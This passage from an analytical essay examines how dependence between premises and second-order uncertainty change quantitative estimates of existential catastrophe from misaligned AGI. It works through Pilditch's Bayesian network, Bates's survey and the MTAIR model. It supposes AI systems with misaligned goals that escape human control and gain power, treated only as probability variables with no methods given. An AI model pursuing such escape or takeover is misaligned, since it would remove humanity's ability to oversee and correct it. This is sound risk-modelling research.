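| Incentive to build and deploy | 80% if the AGI is opaque; if not, anywhere from 1% to 80%, depending on which of the three dangers above are present |
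| AGI built | 95% with an incentive and 50% without one, but zero unless a build is feasible and a design is viable |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% with an incentive and 10% without one, but zero unless an AGI exists and has the motive, opportunity and means |

The full tables contain 68 probabilities. Of these, 43 must logically be zero, so Pilditch had to judge the other 25, along with the five starting values. Without independence assumptions, describing 11 true-or-false variables would take 2,047 numbers.

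The simulation then ran the network for each year, with the five starting probabilities changing steadily over time. For every year it drew 10,000 sets of inputs from distributions around the central values. Each of the five starting values in 2070 has a standard deviation of 14.16 percentage points, so one standard deviation either side of Pilditch's 65% for a viable design covers roughly 50% to 80%.

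| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI built | 31.55% | 58.12% |
| Existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI | 1.68% | 6.53% |
| The same, if an AGI has been built | 5.32% | 11.22% |

The standard deviation of the catastrophe estimate is 1.25 percentage points in 2070 and 4.32 in 2100. Although each starting value changes roughly linearly, the risk almost quadruples over those 30 years because a catastrophe requires several of the variables to be true at once.

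### Recalculating the 2070 figure

Pilditch didn't publish the following calculation, but anyone can reproduce it from his central values. A catastrophe needs a viable design, a feasible build and a susceptible system. Given these, the AGI has enough power, and it is both misaligned and able to escape control with probability

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.472

If all three dangers are present, there is an incentive to deploy the AGI with probability 0.8 if it is opaque and 0.01 if it isn't, which averages to 0.405. An AGI then gets built and causes a catastrophe with probability

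0.405 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.595 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.395

The total is

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 × 0.395 = 1.6%

This is close to the simulation's 1.68%, as expected. The risk is linear in each input when the others are fixed, so averaging over independent draws gives the same result as using the average inputs. The small gap may arise because any simulation has to adjust draws that would fall below 0% or above 100%.

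Now suppose a forecaster knows only the marginal probabilities of the final variable's five parents. They are 0.442 for misaligned goals, 0.442 for escape from control, 0.13 for sufficient power, 0.322 for an AGI being built, and 0.658 for an incentive. If the forecaster treats them as independent, the risk comes to about 0.5%, a third of the correct figure. Adding the connections one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

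| Connections included | Risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54% |
| Everything depends on whether a design is viable | 1.77% |
| System blindness affects both misalignment and control | 1.80% |
| An incentive makes a build more likely | 2.18% |
| Visible danger reduces the incentive | 1.58% |

The need for a viable design accounts for more than the whole difference. Without one, an AGI can't exist, have misaligned goals, escape control or gain power. Multiplying the four marginal probabilities therefore includes the 65% chance of a viable design four times, which contributes a factor of 18% instead of 65%.

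But this is the easiest kind of dependence to handle. A viable design is a prerequisite, so a forecaster who follows the chain rule estimates the probability of misaligned goals given that one exists. Carlsmith's list treats prerequisites this way. The threefold gap is therefore a good reason not to multiply marginals, but it doesn't suggest that Carlsmith's 5% is too low.

System blindness is closer to a driver such as alignment difficulty, because it makes two premises more likely without being necessary for either. Once a design exists, it raises the joint probability of misalignment and escape only from 0.462 to 0.472. The increase is small because blindness moves each probability by only 0.2, so the covariance formula for a driver with two states gives an excess of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2, or just under 0.01.

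The last connection in the table has the opposite effect. Once a design exists, the incentive has a probability of 0.58 on average, but only 0.405 if the AGI is misaligned, uncontrollable and powerful, because some developers see the danger and hold back. Whether they do depends largely on how opaque the AGI is. The total risk is 2.9% with an opaque AGI and 0.2% with a transparent one, so opacity matters far more than system blindness in this network. That conclusion depends on Pilditch giving the incentive a probability of 1% when people can see that an AGI is misaligned and uncontrollable. If competition led companies to deploy such a system 30% of the time, the risk with a transparent AGI would rise from 0.2% to about 1.2%.

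Pilditch warns that people who overlook a shared cause will be overconfident in their conclusions. He quotes a story in which Abraham Lincoln points out that a rumour heard through two channels is no stronger than one heard once. This holds for two pieces of evidence for the same claim. But when an argument needs every premise to be true, a shared cause that makes each premise more likely also makes them more likely to be true together. In Pilditch's own network, ignoring the connections makes the answer too low.

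In his introductory example, Pilditch first gives an AGI build a 30% chance of being feasible and an 80% chance of happening if feasible, for a total of 24%. He then adds incentives, which exist with probability 60%. A feasible build now happens with probability 90% if there is an incentive and 5% if there isn't, and the total falls to about 17%. Pilditch describes the difference as a systematic error from leaving out a parent. But the new figures give a feasible build a 56% chance of happening on average, which contradicts the original 80%. If the 80% had been a correct average over incentives, adding the parent wouldn't have changed the total.

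### The shared causes that Pilditch left out

Pilditch treats the five starting variables as independent within each year. For the first two, a viable design and a feasible build, this assumption matters more than system blindness does. The 65% for a viable design comes from Carlsmith's work, and the 65% for a feasible build comes from estimates of when enough computing power will be affordable. Multiplying them gives a 42% chance that both hold by 2070, but Carlsmith gave 65% to his whole first premise, that building such AI systems becomes possible and affordable.

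The pace of AI progress is an obvious common cause of the two conditions, since it affects both software and the money available for hardware. If the conditions always occurred together, the chance of both would be 65% and the risk would rise from 1.6% to 2.4%. The true risk is probably between these figures, since cheap hardware doesn't guarantee a good design. A single timelines variable would have made the dependence between the conditions explicit.

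Pilditch's network also has no variable for takeoff speed, or for warning shots, which takeoff speed probably affects. He refers to warning shots when explaining his values for system susceptibility, system blindness, misaligned goals, escape from control and incentives, but the network can't represent a world in which their absence makes all of these worse at once.

Invented numbers suggest how much this might matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to get few or many warning shots, and adjust three of Pilditch's inputs so that their averages stay the same:

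| | Few warning shots | Many warning shots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Susceptible system | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| System blindness | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The risk by 2070 then rises from 1.6% to 2.0%, even without changing any of the tables for misalignment, control or incentives.

The model also has no variable for alignment difficulty, since the 60% and 80% probabilities of misaligned goals are fixed table entries. The simulation varies them to reflect uncertainty about the estimates, but finding that alignment is hard would not automatically change the probabilities of both misaligned goals and escape from control.

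AI has progressed faster than the model's dates imply. The model gives only a 5.6% chance that anyone builds an AGI by 2043. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts in almost all intellectual work before 2028. The definitions differ, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

If a viable design and a feasible build are made certain and everything else stays the same, the risk becomes 3.7%. Multiplying the marginal probabilities would now give 4.2%, which is too high instead of too low. The main shared prerequisite no longer creates dependence because it is no longer uncertain. Most of the remaining dependence arises because visible danger tends to discourage deployment.

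Even the 3.7% figure combines an early arrival with conditions meant for 2070. Pilditch expected opacity, susceptibility and system blindness to increase over time, so his network would use lower values for all three if AGI arrived in the late 2020s. Short timelines would make each AGI safer, because the world it entered would be less connected and easier to understand. The network doesn't include the opposing effect, which is that short timelines leave less time for alignment research. Pilditch also notes that the risk given a completed build doesn't depend on exactly when the build happened. The time-ordering model by the pseudonymous writer Froolow addresses this problem.

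### Models from 2025 and 2026

More recent models have better evidence for some drivers but cover less of the argument. The AI Futures Model simulates timelines and takeoff speed together, so assumptions about AI research affect both. It gives no probability of catastrophe and has no variable for alignment difficulty. SaferAI's networks estimate harm, with AI capability as a shared parent, but only for particular kinds of cyberattack.

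Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, cover a much wider range of outcomes. They distinguish four routes to catastrophe: autonomous misalignment, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They give each route its own formula for a risk score, but leave the formulas as placeholders without numbers and decline to estimate the probability of extinction.

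They do warn that separate safeguards may fail together if they rely on the same institutions, infrastructure or information. They also give every route the same three inputs: AI capability, access to the outside world and weakness of safeguards. These inputs work much like parent nodes, although the scores aren't probabilities and there is no network to calculate how often several routes lead to disaster.

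If a modeller added probabilities, the strength of safeguards would act like the shared driver in the second section. Compared with treating failures as independent, accounting for this shared cause would raise the chance that every safeguard on a single route fails, but lower the chance that at least one of the four routes leads to disaster.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat speed as the time between important new AI capabilities compared with the time people need to assess and respond to each one. This is a useful alternative to measuring takeoff in years, because a one-year takeoff could be easier to manage with regulators who respond in a month than a five-year takeoff with regulators who need a decade. But response time would have to be a separate parent, because governments can shorten it without slowing AI down.

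They also point out that a successful policy can make a conditional probability look worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global catastrophe, and a fifth of such catastrophes would be permanent. A policy prevents half of the permanent ones and three quarters of the others. The total chance of a permanent catastrophe falls from 2% to 1%, but the chance that a catastrophe is permanent, if one occurs, rises from 20% to 33%. Someone comparing only the conditional probabilities would conclude that the policy had failed.

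| Model | Timelines | Takeoff speed | Alignment difficulty | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and Shah | No | Sudden jumps only | One box comparing it with capability gains, plus related questions | None |
| MTAIR | Yes | Yes | Spread over several parts | Planned |
| Pilditch | Split into design and feasibility | No | Fixed table entries | Yes |
| AI Futures Model | Yes | Yes | No | For timelines and takeoff only |
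| SaferAI | No | No | No | For cyberattacks only |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | No | Discussed in words | Misalignment as an input, without values | None |

None of these models has all three drivers as separate parent nodes with probabilities attached.

### Risk estimates for separate scenarios

Some forecasters estimate a separate risk for each of several scenarios instead of building a network, but "scenario" has two meanings here. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes a method that divides a risk such as cyberattacks into representative sequences of events. For each sequence, the modeller estimates how often someone starts it, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do. These scenarios can all occur in the same world, so the modeller can add their expected damages. Scenarios such as "hard alignment" and "easy alignment" are mutually exclusive, so the modeller must weight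 the risk in each by its probability.

Published estimates of this second kind usually vary one factor at a time. The scenarios behind the 45% and 25% risks based on *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* differ only in when superintelligence arrives, and those behind the AI Futures Project's 75% and 40% risks differ only in whether governments regulate. Each pair could supply the rows for one parent node. Neither pair includes the probabilities of its scenarios, so neither gives an overall risk.

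The pairs are harder to combine because the 45% already averages over possible government responses, whereas the 75% assumes there is none. Multiplying the risk by a fixed ratio for each driver can also overstate the combined risk, as the three-driver network from the previous section shows. The overall risk in that network is 11.8%. It rises to 19.5% if we learn only that timelines are short, 22.3% if we learn only that takeoff is fast, and 23.6% if we learn only that alignment is hard. Multiplying 11.8% by the three corresponding ratios gives 74% for a world with all three dangers, but the correct figure is 53%.

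Most of the error comes from timelines and takeoff speed. Fast takeoff is more common when timelines are short, so the ratio for each includes part of the other's effect. With a higher starting risk, the same method could give a probability above 100%. To find the risk in a world with short timelines, fast takeoff and hard alignment, a forecaster therefore has to estimate it for that combination or calculate it from a network that connects the three.

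## Dependence between events and dependence between estimates

The arrows in a network such as Pilditch's represent dependence between events. Two events are dependent when something in the world, such as a fast takeoff, makes them more likely to happen together. But people also use "correlation" to mean dependence between estimates, which arises when the errors in several probability estimates tend to be in the same direction. For example, a forecaster who overrates how capable AI will be is likely to overestimate the probability of every step that depends on that capability. A group can make this mistake together if its members have read the same essays.

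Modellers who study such errors use second-order uncertainty. They list the probabilities a step might have and say how likely each one is, instead of giving the step a single probability.

### When one parent node can represent both

A parent node can represent either kind of dependence. When we don't know a coin's bias, a run of heads raises our estimate of the chance of another head, because the run is evidence about the bias. This happens even though no toss affects the next. A modeller can treat disagreement between forecasters in the same way, with a node whose states are "the optimist is right" and "the pessimist is right", and the mixture formula still applies.

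A modeller who wants to compare policies needs drivers, such as takeoff speed, in the model, because a government might be able to slow takeoff but no policy can change which forecaster is right.

Sometimes both nodes would describe the same disagreement. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist disagree only about how likely alignment is to be hard. They agree that each of two steps has probability 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, and that nothing else connects the steps.

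| | Alignment is hard | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Optimist | 10% | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Average | 50% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

Both forecasters have conditioned step 2 correctly on step 1. Even so, a modeller who averages their answers to each step and then multiplies gets 0.50 × 0.58 = 0.29, whereas their totals average 0.34. The missing 0.05 is the covariance of their estimates. For any two uncertain numbers x and y,

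E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E stands for the average. This is the identity behind the earlier covariance formula for events. Here x is the estimate for step 1 and y is the estimate for step 2.

A modeller who instead makes alignment difficulty a parent of both steps, with a 50% probability of "hard", also gets 0.34. Adding 0.05 because the forecasters' estimates are correlated would give 0.39 and count the same disagreement twice. A separate node for the forecasters is useful only if they disagree about something else, such as the values 0.8 and 0.2.

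Neither node is suited to representing a forecaster's habit of giving high estimates on every question. That person's estimates are correlated for reasons unrelated to AI, so the modeller should correct them before using them. An error that all forecasters share is harder to deal with because it doesn't make their estimates differ.

### Bates's survey

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (first published in 2022 under the name Froolow) applies second-order uncertainty to Carlsmith's argument and concludes that the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. The essay later won $25,000 in an Open Philanthropy contest, although the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023).

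Bates surveyed 42 readers of websites where people often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates asked them to assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence, which removed Carlsmith's first premise, and added a step that nobody deliberately sets the AI a catastrophic task. The average answers ranged from 57.0% for permanent disempowerment to 97.2% for strong incentives, and the six averages multiply to 18.7%.

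A computer then picked one answer at random for each step, usually from six different respondents, and multiplied them. It did this 5,000 times. Just over half the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people worried about AI systematically overestimate it.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate one, we convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the matching root (the square root for two numbers, the cube root for three) and convert the result back to a probability. Very low probabilities lower this average much more than they lower an ordinary mean. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 products was 9.65%.

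The survey averages for the individual steps were also geometric means of odds, and very high answers pull those up. The arithmetic means of the same answers multiply to 9.74%, almost the same as the mean of the random products, so the random mixing hardly changed the mean. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the choice of average, first for the answers to each step and then for the products.

Mixing the respondents' answers removed the dependence between them. Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlation. In Bates's example, alignment may be easy if the first human-level AI copies a human brain, because the copy would already have human values. The probability of easy alignment may therefore depend on how and when AI arrives. An attempt to adapt the method to such cases failed.

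One reader of the essay proposed multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the random products.

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Missing answers account for some of the gap between 9.65% and 17.3%, but most of it probably comes from covariance, because respondents who gave a high figure for one step tended to give high figures for others. In reply to the reader, the essay's author suggested that correlation might be lowering the result by about half. The author thought this tolerable when people don't know the risk to within a factor of ten, but it is still a large error for one assumption to cause.

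Which row is better depends on why a respondent's answers are correlated. If they follow from a coherent view of AI that might be right, the modeller should keep them together. If they reflect only the respondent's temperament, mixing answers across respondents removes a distortion. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so its ordinary mean could reasonably be anywhere from about 10% to 17%. Both figures describe the opinions of a small, self-selected group in 2022, so they are weak evidence about the actual risk.

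### The Analytica model

The Analytica model that the 2023 workshop discussed also puts second-order uncertainty on Carlsmith's six steps. For each step, its builders, from the MTAIR project, fitted a logit-normal distribution to the answers of experts who had reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy. This distribution is a bell curve for the logarithm of the odds, so every probability stays between 0 and 1.

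With the distributions centred on the reviewers' median answers, the model gave about a 10% chance that an expert would put the total risk above 17%, and a 5% chance that they would put it above 27%. But the model draws the six answers independently, so it describes an imaginary expert whose opinion on one step is unrelated to their opinions on the others.

The builders also centred the six distributions on Carlsmith's figures and gradually widened them. With no second-order uncertainty, the total risk equalled his estimate of 5%. As the uncertainty grew, the median fell to about 0.75%, while the mean fell only slightly.

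The identity for E[xy] explains why the mean barely moved. Independent draws have no covariance, so the mean of the product is the product of the means. If the builders had held the mean of each step fixed, the overall mean would not have changed. They held the medians fixed instead, and widening a logit-normal distribution around a fixed median moves its mean towards 50%. The means therefore fell slightly for the steps that Carlsmith rated at 95%, 80% and 65%, and rose slightly for the two he rated at 40%.

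The median fell because a draw below the mean shrinks a product by a larger factor than a draw equally far above the mean raises it. If one step's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1 and another's rises from 0.5 to 0.9, their average is unchanged, but their product falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

The builders wrote that the covariances between the estimates are probably not zero, for many reasons, and that their model leaves them out. The fall in the median depends on this omission. If a single error moved all six estimates up or down together, their product would rise and fall with it. As the distributions widened, the median of that product would stay at 5.1%, the product of the six medians, while the mean would usually rise.

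### What correlated errors do to the mean

Suppose we think that each of two steps has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, and that the two values are equally likely. The product then has three possible values.

| Probability that both steps happen | Chance, if the two vary independently | Chance, if they vary together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.09 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.81 | 25% | 50% |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.41 |

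Each step averages 0.5 in both cases. When the two vary together, they are either both 0.4 above average or both 0.4 below, so their covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which raises the mean of their product from 0.25 to 0.41. With six such steps, the mean of the product is one in 64 if they vary independently and about one in four if they vary together.

The effect is also large with Carlsmith's figures. Suppose the true odds of each of his six steps are equally likely to be three times his estimate or a third of it. If the errors are independent, the mean risk is 4.7%. If they all go in the same direction, the risk is either 29.0% or 0.2%, and the mean is 14.6%.

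This doesn't show that Carlsmith should have said 14.6%, because his conditional probabilities may already include the covariance. In the two-step example, someone who thinks the probabilities vary together and conditions correctly gives the first step 0.5 and the second 0.82, which already multiply to 0.41. The correction applies if the forecaster gave the second step 0.5, or if a modeller has averaged several people's answers one step at a time.

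Knowing nothing about the steps isn't a reason to treat the errors in their estimated probabilities as independent. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model that divides AI risk into layers. He argues that someone with no grounds for preferring one outcome to another should give catastrophe a higher probability than might first appear, because of how the layers are related. In an invented example with six steps, each step's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the six probabilities are independent, the mean of their product is one in 64. If all six steps share a single unknown probability, the mean is one in seven. Someone could describe either assumption as complete ignorance about each step.

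### Which number a decision-maker should use

A decision-maker who needs one number should use the mean of the total risk, including any covariance. In the independent version of the two-step example, the median is 0.09 and the mean is 0.25. Across 100 unrelated cases, we would expect both steps to happen in about 25, not nine, so an insurer who set premiums by the median would charge too little to cover the expected claims.

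The median also depends on how the modeller words the argument. Suppose people survive only if two safeguards both work, and that each works with probability 0.1 or 0.9, independently and with equal chances. The mean probability of survival is 25%, so the mean risk is 75%. The median probability is 9%, so the median risk is 91%. Judged by the median, second-order uncertainty seems to raise the risk here, but it seems to lower the risk in an argument where catastrophe requires every step to happen. The Analytica model's builders pointed out this reversal and called the apparent fall in risk an illusion.

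Bates took the random-mixing method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. For that question, the whole distribution matters. If a coin toss decided whether there would be 10 billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but finding none would be no surprise. Catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so its overall probability depends only on the average of the distribution. If a coin toss decided whether the probability was 10% or zero, the overall probability would be 5%.

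The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend than the median because it has performed well in tests of combining several people's forecasts of one event. Some forecasters use it by default for that reason. But Bates used it to average thousands of products that no respondent had endorsed. Even when applied to one total per respondent, it gives 2.3% if each total is the product of that person's six answers, and 23.2% if it is their direct estimate of the whole risk. A few extremely small products probably explain much of this gap. When the estimates come from rival views of the world, and we can say how likely each view is to be right, the laws of probability require the ordinary mean, weighted by those probabilities.

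The mean does leave out useful information. In discussing the essay, its author imagined a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that local houses wired by a bad electrician have a 50% chance of fire, while the rest have a 1% chance. The overall risk is still 10% if there is about an 18% chance that the bad electrician wired this house. The fair price of insurance hasn't changed, but it is now worth paying someone to inspect the wiring.

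This works because the wiring is a fact someone can check. A risk of 10% could equally be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or an even chance of 1% or 19%, and we can't tell from the numbers alone which split is useful. In the survey, the low-risk "worlds" are combinations of different people's answers, so there is no corresponding fact to investigate. Splitting the risk by drivers is more meaningful because each of the eight worlds in the three-driver network has a particular timeline, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, so researchers know what to look for.

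Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that decision-makers need more than a probability, because uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. He would also ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. If we have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. Two experts might both put the risk of extinction at 25%, one with firm evidence on both sides and the other with almost none.

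The additional answers would show where research might change the estimate, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention still has to weigh the possible outcomes. The answers also don't avoid the problem of dependent estimates. Lohn's example of combining conflicting evidence has two witnesses, one 80% reliable and the other 75%, who accuse different people. He multiplies 80% by 25% to find the chance that only the first is reliable. This assumes the witnesses' reliability is independent, which would be wrong for two AI experts who rely on the same study.

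## How results change with the choice of drivers

The three-driver network gives a risk of 11.8%, but different drivers would give a different answer. To compare the choices fairly, we fix each premise's average probability at 0.675 for A (someone builds dangerous AI by the end of 2035), 0.40 for M (someone deploys a misaligned system) and 0.299 for C (people fail to correct the problem). The total risk then changes only because the premises become more or less dependent on one another.

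To remove a driver, we replace the rows that it separates with their weighted average. With alignment difficulty as the only driver, for example, M has probability 0.7 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, and C has 0.44 and 0.205. The risk is

0.675 × (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.205) = 10.0%

| Drivers in the network | Numbers required | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8.1% |
| Takeoff speed | 5 | 8.1% |
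| Timelines | 6 | 8.9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 6 | 10.0% |
| Timelines and takeoff speed | 9 | 9.8% |
| Timelines and alignment difficulty | 10 | 10.8% |
| All three | 14 | 11.8% |

Takeoff speed adds nothing by itself because it affects only C, and a cause of one premise can't make two premises dependent. It matters in the full network because a fast takeoff is more likely when timelines are short, and short timelines also make A and M more likely.

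### Removing or reversing one arrow

A modeller who deletes an arrow has to choose new probabilities for the node it pointed to. Renooij's *Bayesian Network Sensitivity to Arc-Removal* studies how this choice affects the quality of the simplified network. For example, the arrow from timelines to takeoff speed makes the probability of a fast takeoff 0.5 if timelines are short and 0.2 if they are long. If we delete the arrow and use the overall average of 0.35, the risk is 10.8%. Using 0.5 for every world gives 12.4%, and using 0.2 gives 9.2%. Only the average isolates the effect of the arrow, because the other two values also change the overall probability of a fast takeoff.

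Whether short timelines make a fast takeoff more or less likely is disputed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* supports the network's assumption that they make it more likely, since it describes takeoff as probably slower if AI research is not fully automated until 2045. The argument about spare hardware, described earlier, supports the opposite assumption. If we swap the two probabilities, so that a fast takeoff has probability 0.2 with short timelines and 0.5 with long ones, its overall probability is still 0.35 but the risk falls to 9.8%. This changes the risk about as much as deleting alignment difficulty from the diagram.

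The swap also changes the estimated benefit of slowing takeoff by policy. The policy brings the risk to 7.0% in both versions, because it overrides the link. This is a reduction of 4.8 percentage points with the original link but only 2.9 with the reversed one, because fast takeoffs then happen mostly in worlds with long timelines, which are less dangerous.

### Changing a prior

So far the premises' average probabilities have stayed fixed. Changing the probability that alignment is hard also changes the averages for M and C, and has a larger effect on the risk. The full network gives a risk of 7.8% if that probability is 0.2 and 15.7% if it is 0.6. The risk rises linearly, by about two percentage points for each 10-point increase in the probability.

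An error in a prior can offset an error in the network's structure. A forecaster who ignores all dependence but gives hard alignment a probability of 0.6 gets 11.7%, almost exactly what the full network gives when that probability is 0.4. Two people can agree on the total while disagreeing about both the evidence on alignment and how the premises are connected.

Modellers often test a network by changing one number at a time. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) shows that this can mislead them about which numbers matter, because changes to several numbers can reinforce one another. In the three-driver network, raising the probability of hard alignment from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 3.9 points, and raising the probability of short timelines from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 3.1. Making both changes adds 7.9 points, more than the 7.0 that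 the separate effects sum to. To avoid this problem, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli add a variable to the network for each uncertain number, so that all can vary at once.

### Ranking the drivers by variance

A modeller with limited time needs to know which driver deserves the most research. One way to decide is to ask how far the risk estimate would move, on average, if we learned the driver's state. For alignment difficulty, as shown earlier, it would move from 11.8% to 23.6% (hard) or 3.9% (easy). We square each change and average the squares, weighting them by the probabilities of the two states:

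0.4 × (0.236 − 0.118)² + 0.6 × (0.039 − 0.118)² ≈ 0.0093

This is the variance that alignment difficulty explains. The same calculation gives 0.0060 for both timelines and takeoff speed. A driver explains a lot of variance if its states imply very different risks and we are unsure which state is true.

Across the eight possible worlds, the risk has a variance of 0.0237. Alignment difficulty explains 39% of it and each of the other two drivers explains 25%. These shares are smaller if we divide by the variance of the outcome itself, as *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) does when it applies the method to a Bayesian network of public opinion. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and at a risk of 11.8% that outcome has a variance of 0.104. By this measure alignment difficulty explains 9%, and all three drivers together explain only 23%, because even someone who knew the state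 of every driver usually couldn't tell whether a catastrophe would follow.

The simple shares are harder to interpret when drivers are correlated. Timelines and takeoff speed each explain 0.0060 on their own but only 0.0099 together, because knowing one gives some information about the other. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), correlation can make the shares add up to more than 100%.

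*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) examines a way round this problem from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's earnings fairly among its members. For a network, we imagine learning the drivers one at a time, record how much more of the variance each one explains, and average these amounts over every possible order (six for three drivers). The resulting shares are never negative and always add up to 100%.

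Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper suggests checking whether such a ranking stays the same when the inputs change. The next table shows the results of this check for the three-driver network.

| Version of the network | Alignment difficulty | Timelines | Takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Hard alignment has probability 0.2 | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Hard alignment has probability 0.6 | 39% | 31% | 30% |
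| Link between timelines and takeoff reversed | 59% | 26% | 15% |

Alignment difficulty ranks first in every version by the more complex measure. By the simpler measure, though, it ranks last when hard alignment has probability 0.6, explaining 0.0093, compared with 0.0099 for timelines and 0.0097 for takeoff speed. Jackson and colleagues point out that a stable ranking suggests that a model is internally coherent but doesn't guarantee that it describes the real world.

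*Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2021) describes another measure, the "total index", which helps modellers decide which variables to leave out. It is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when we know everything except one variable. If it is close to zero, the modeller can fix that variable at any value and remove it. None of the three drivers can be removed this way, since the lowest total index, for takeoff speed, is 23%.

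### Omitted, coarse and vague drivers

All these tests assume that the network includes the right drivers. Suppose it is missing a driver for government competence, and that competent and incompetent governments are equally likely. A competent government lowers every probability of M by a fifth and every probability of C by two fifths, and an incompetent one raises them by the same fractions. The average probability in each row stays the same, but the risk in every world is multiplied by 1.08, the average of 0.8 × 0.6 and 1.2 × 1.4, so the total rises from 11.8% to 12.7%.

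This correction is needed only if the expert who filled in the table for C hadn't already allowed for what a misaligned deployment reveals about the government.

Omissions can also favour one conclusion. *All Models Are Wrong* (Sterman, 2002) describes the economist William Nordhaus's influential 1992 model of climate and the economy. In it, 36% of carbon emissions disappeared because the model had no forests or ocean layers where carbon could build up. Even a basic correction increased the warming from a given amount of emissions, which weakened Nordhaus's case for low carbon taxes. Sterman argues that results are usually far more sensitive to what a model includes than to its numerical inputs, but modellers rarely test this.

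A driver in the diagram can still be too coarse. "Long timelines" covers both an Automated Coder that arrives in 2029 and one that arrives in 2060, although dangerous AI by 2035 is much more likely in the first case. Suppose half of the long-timeline worlds are early and half are late. A has probability 0.75 in the early worlds and 0.05 in the late ones. If alignment is hard, M has probability 0.7 in the early worlds and 0.5 in the late ones, and if it is easy, 0.15 and 0.05. Each pair averages to the original figure. But a long-timeline world where dangerous AI arrives by 2035 is probably an early one, where M is more likely because developers have had less time to prepare. Splitting the state in two therefore raises the total risk to 12.1%.

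A vague driver can distort the risk estimate more than a coarse one. With alignment difficulty as the only driver, the risk was 10.0%. Suppose the modeller now lets "hard" stand for everything that might go wrong with AI, so that M is certain if alignment is hard and impossible if it is easy. M still averages 0.40. If C is also impossible when alignment is easy, its probability when alignment is hard must be about 0.75 to keep its average at 0.299. The risk is then 0.675 × 0.4 × 0.75, or about 20%, twice the earlier figure. No other driver that affects only M and C could produce a higher risk with the same averages.

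The modeller may not notice the problem, because each premise still has a reasonable average probability. The modeller can check for it by asking an expert to describe a world where alignment is hard but nobody deploys a misaligned system. If the expert can't, the driver probably already includes the premise.

### Different structures that fit the same probabilities

A forecaster's stated probabilities don't determine which drivers belong in the network. In the full network, the premises have conditional probabilities of 0.675, 0.441 and 0.395. A model with no drivers can use the same three numbers and multiply them to get 11.8%. A network with alignment difficulty as its only driver can also reproduce all three. This requires probabilities of 0.741 for M and 0.50 for C if alignment is hard, and 0.241 and 0.18 if it is easy. All three models give the same probability for each premise and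 the same total, but only the full network can be used to work out what would happen if a government slowed takeoff.

Data on how often the premises occur together would help only to a limited extent. *Identification of discrete concentration graph models with one hidden binary variable* (2010) proves that we can recover a two-state hidden cause from its true-or-false effects only if it has at least three. With two effects, the model has five unknown numbers and the data supply only three. With three effects, there are seven of each, and the solution is unique except that we can't tell which state is which. *Model-based Clustering* (2018) describes the further danger that, in latent-variable models more generally, a completely different set of numbers may fit the data equally well.

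Each premise in an argument for catastrophe requires the one before, so the premises provide less information than they would if they could be true or false in any combination. Three such unrestricted premises would have eight possible outcomes, but A, M and C have only four: none is true, only A is, A and M are, or all three are. Because the probabilities of these four outcomes must sum to one, knowing them all exactly gives only three independent numbers, which are too few to determine even one hidden driver.

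### Feedback loops

Some causes of AI risk affect each other. Fast development makes warning shots more likely, and a warning shot may lead governments to slow development. Since a Bayesian network can't contain loops, the modeller has to split such variables by date, as suggested earlier for alignment difficulty.

Here, development in 2027 affects warning shots in 2027, which affect development in 2028. Suppose that development is fast in 2027 and produces a warning shot with probability 0.4. Development in 2028 is fast with probability 0.3 after a warning shot and 0.8 without one. The overall probability of fast development in 2028 is then

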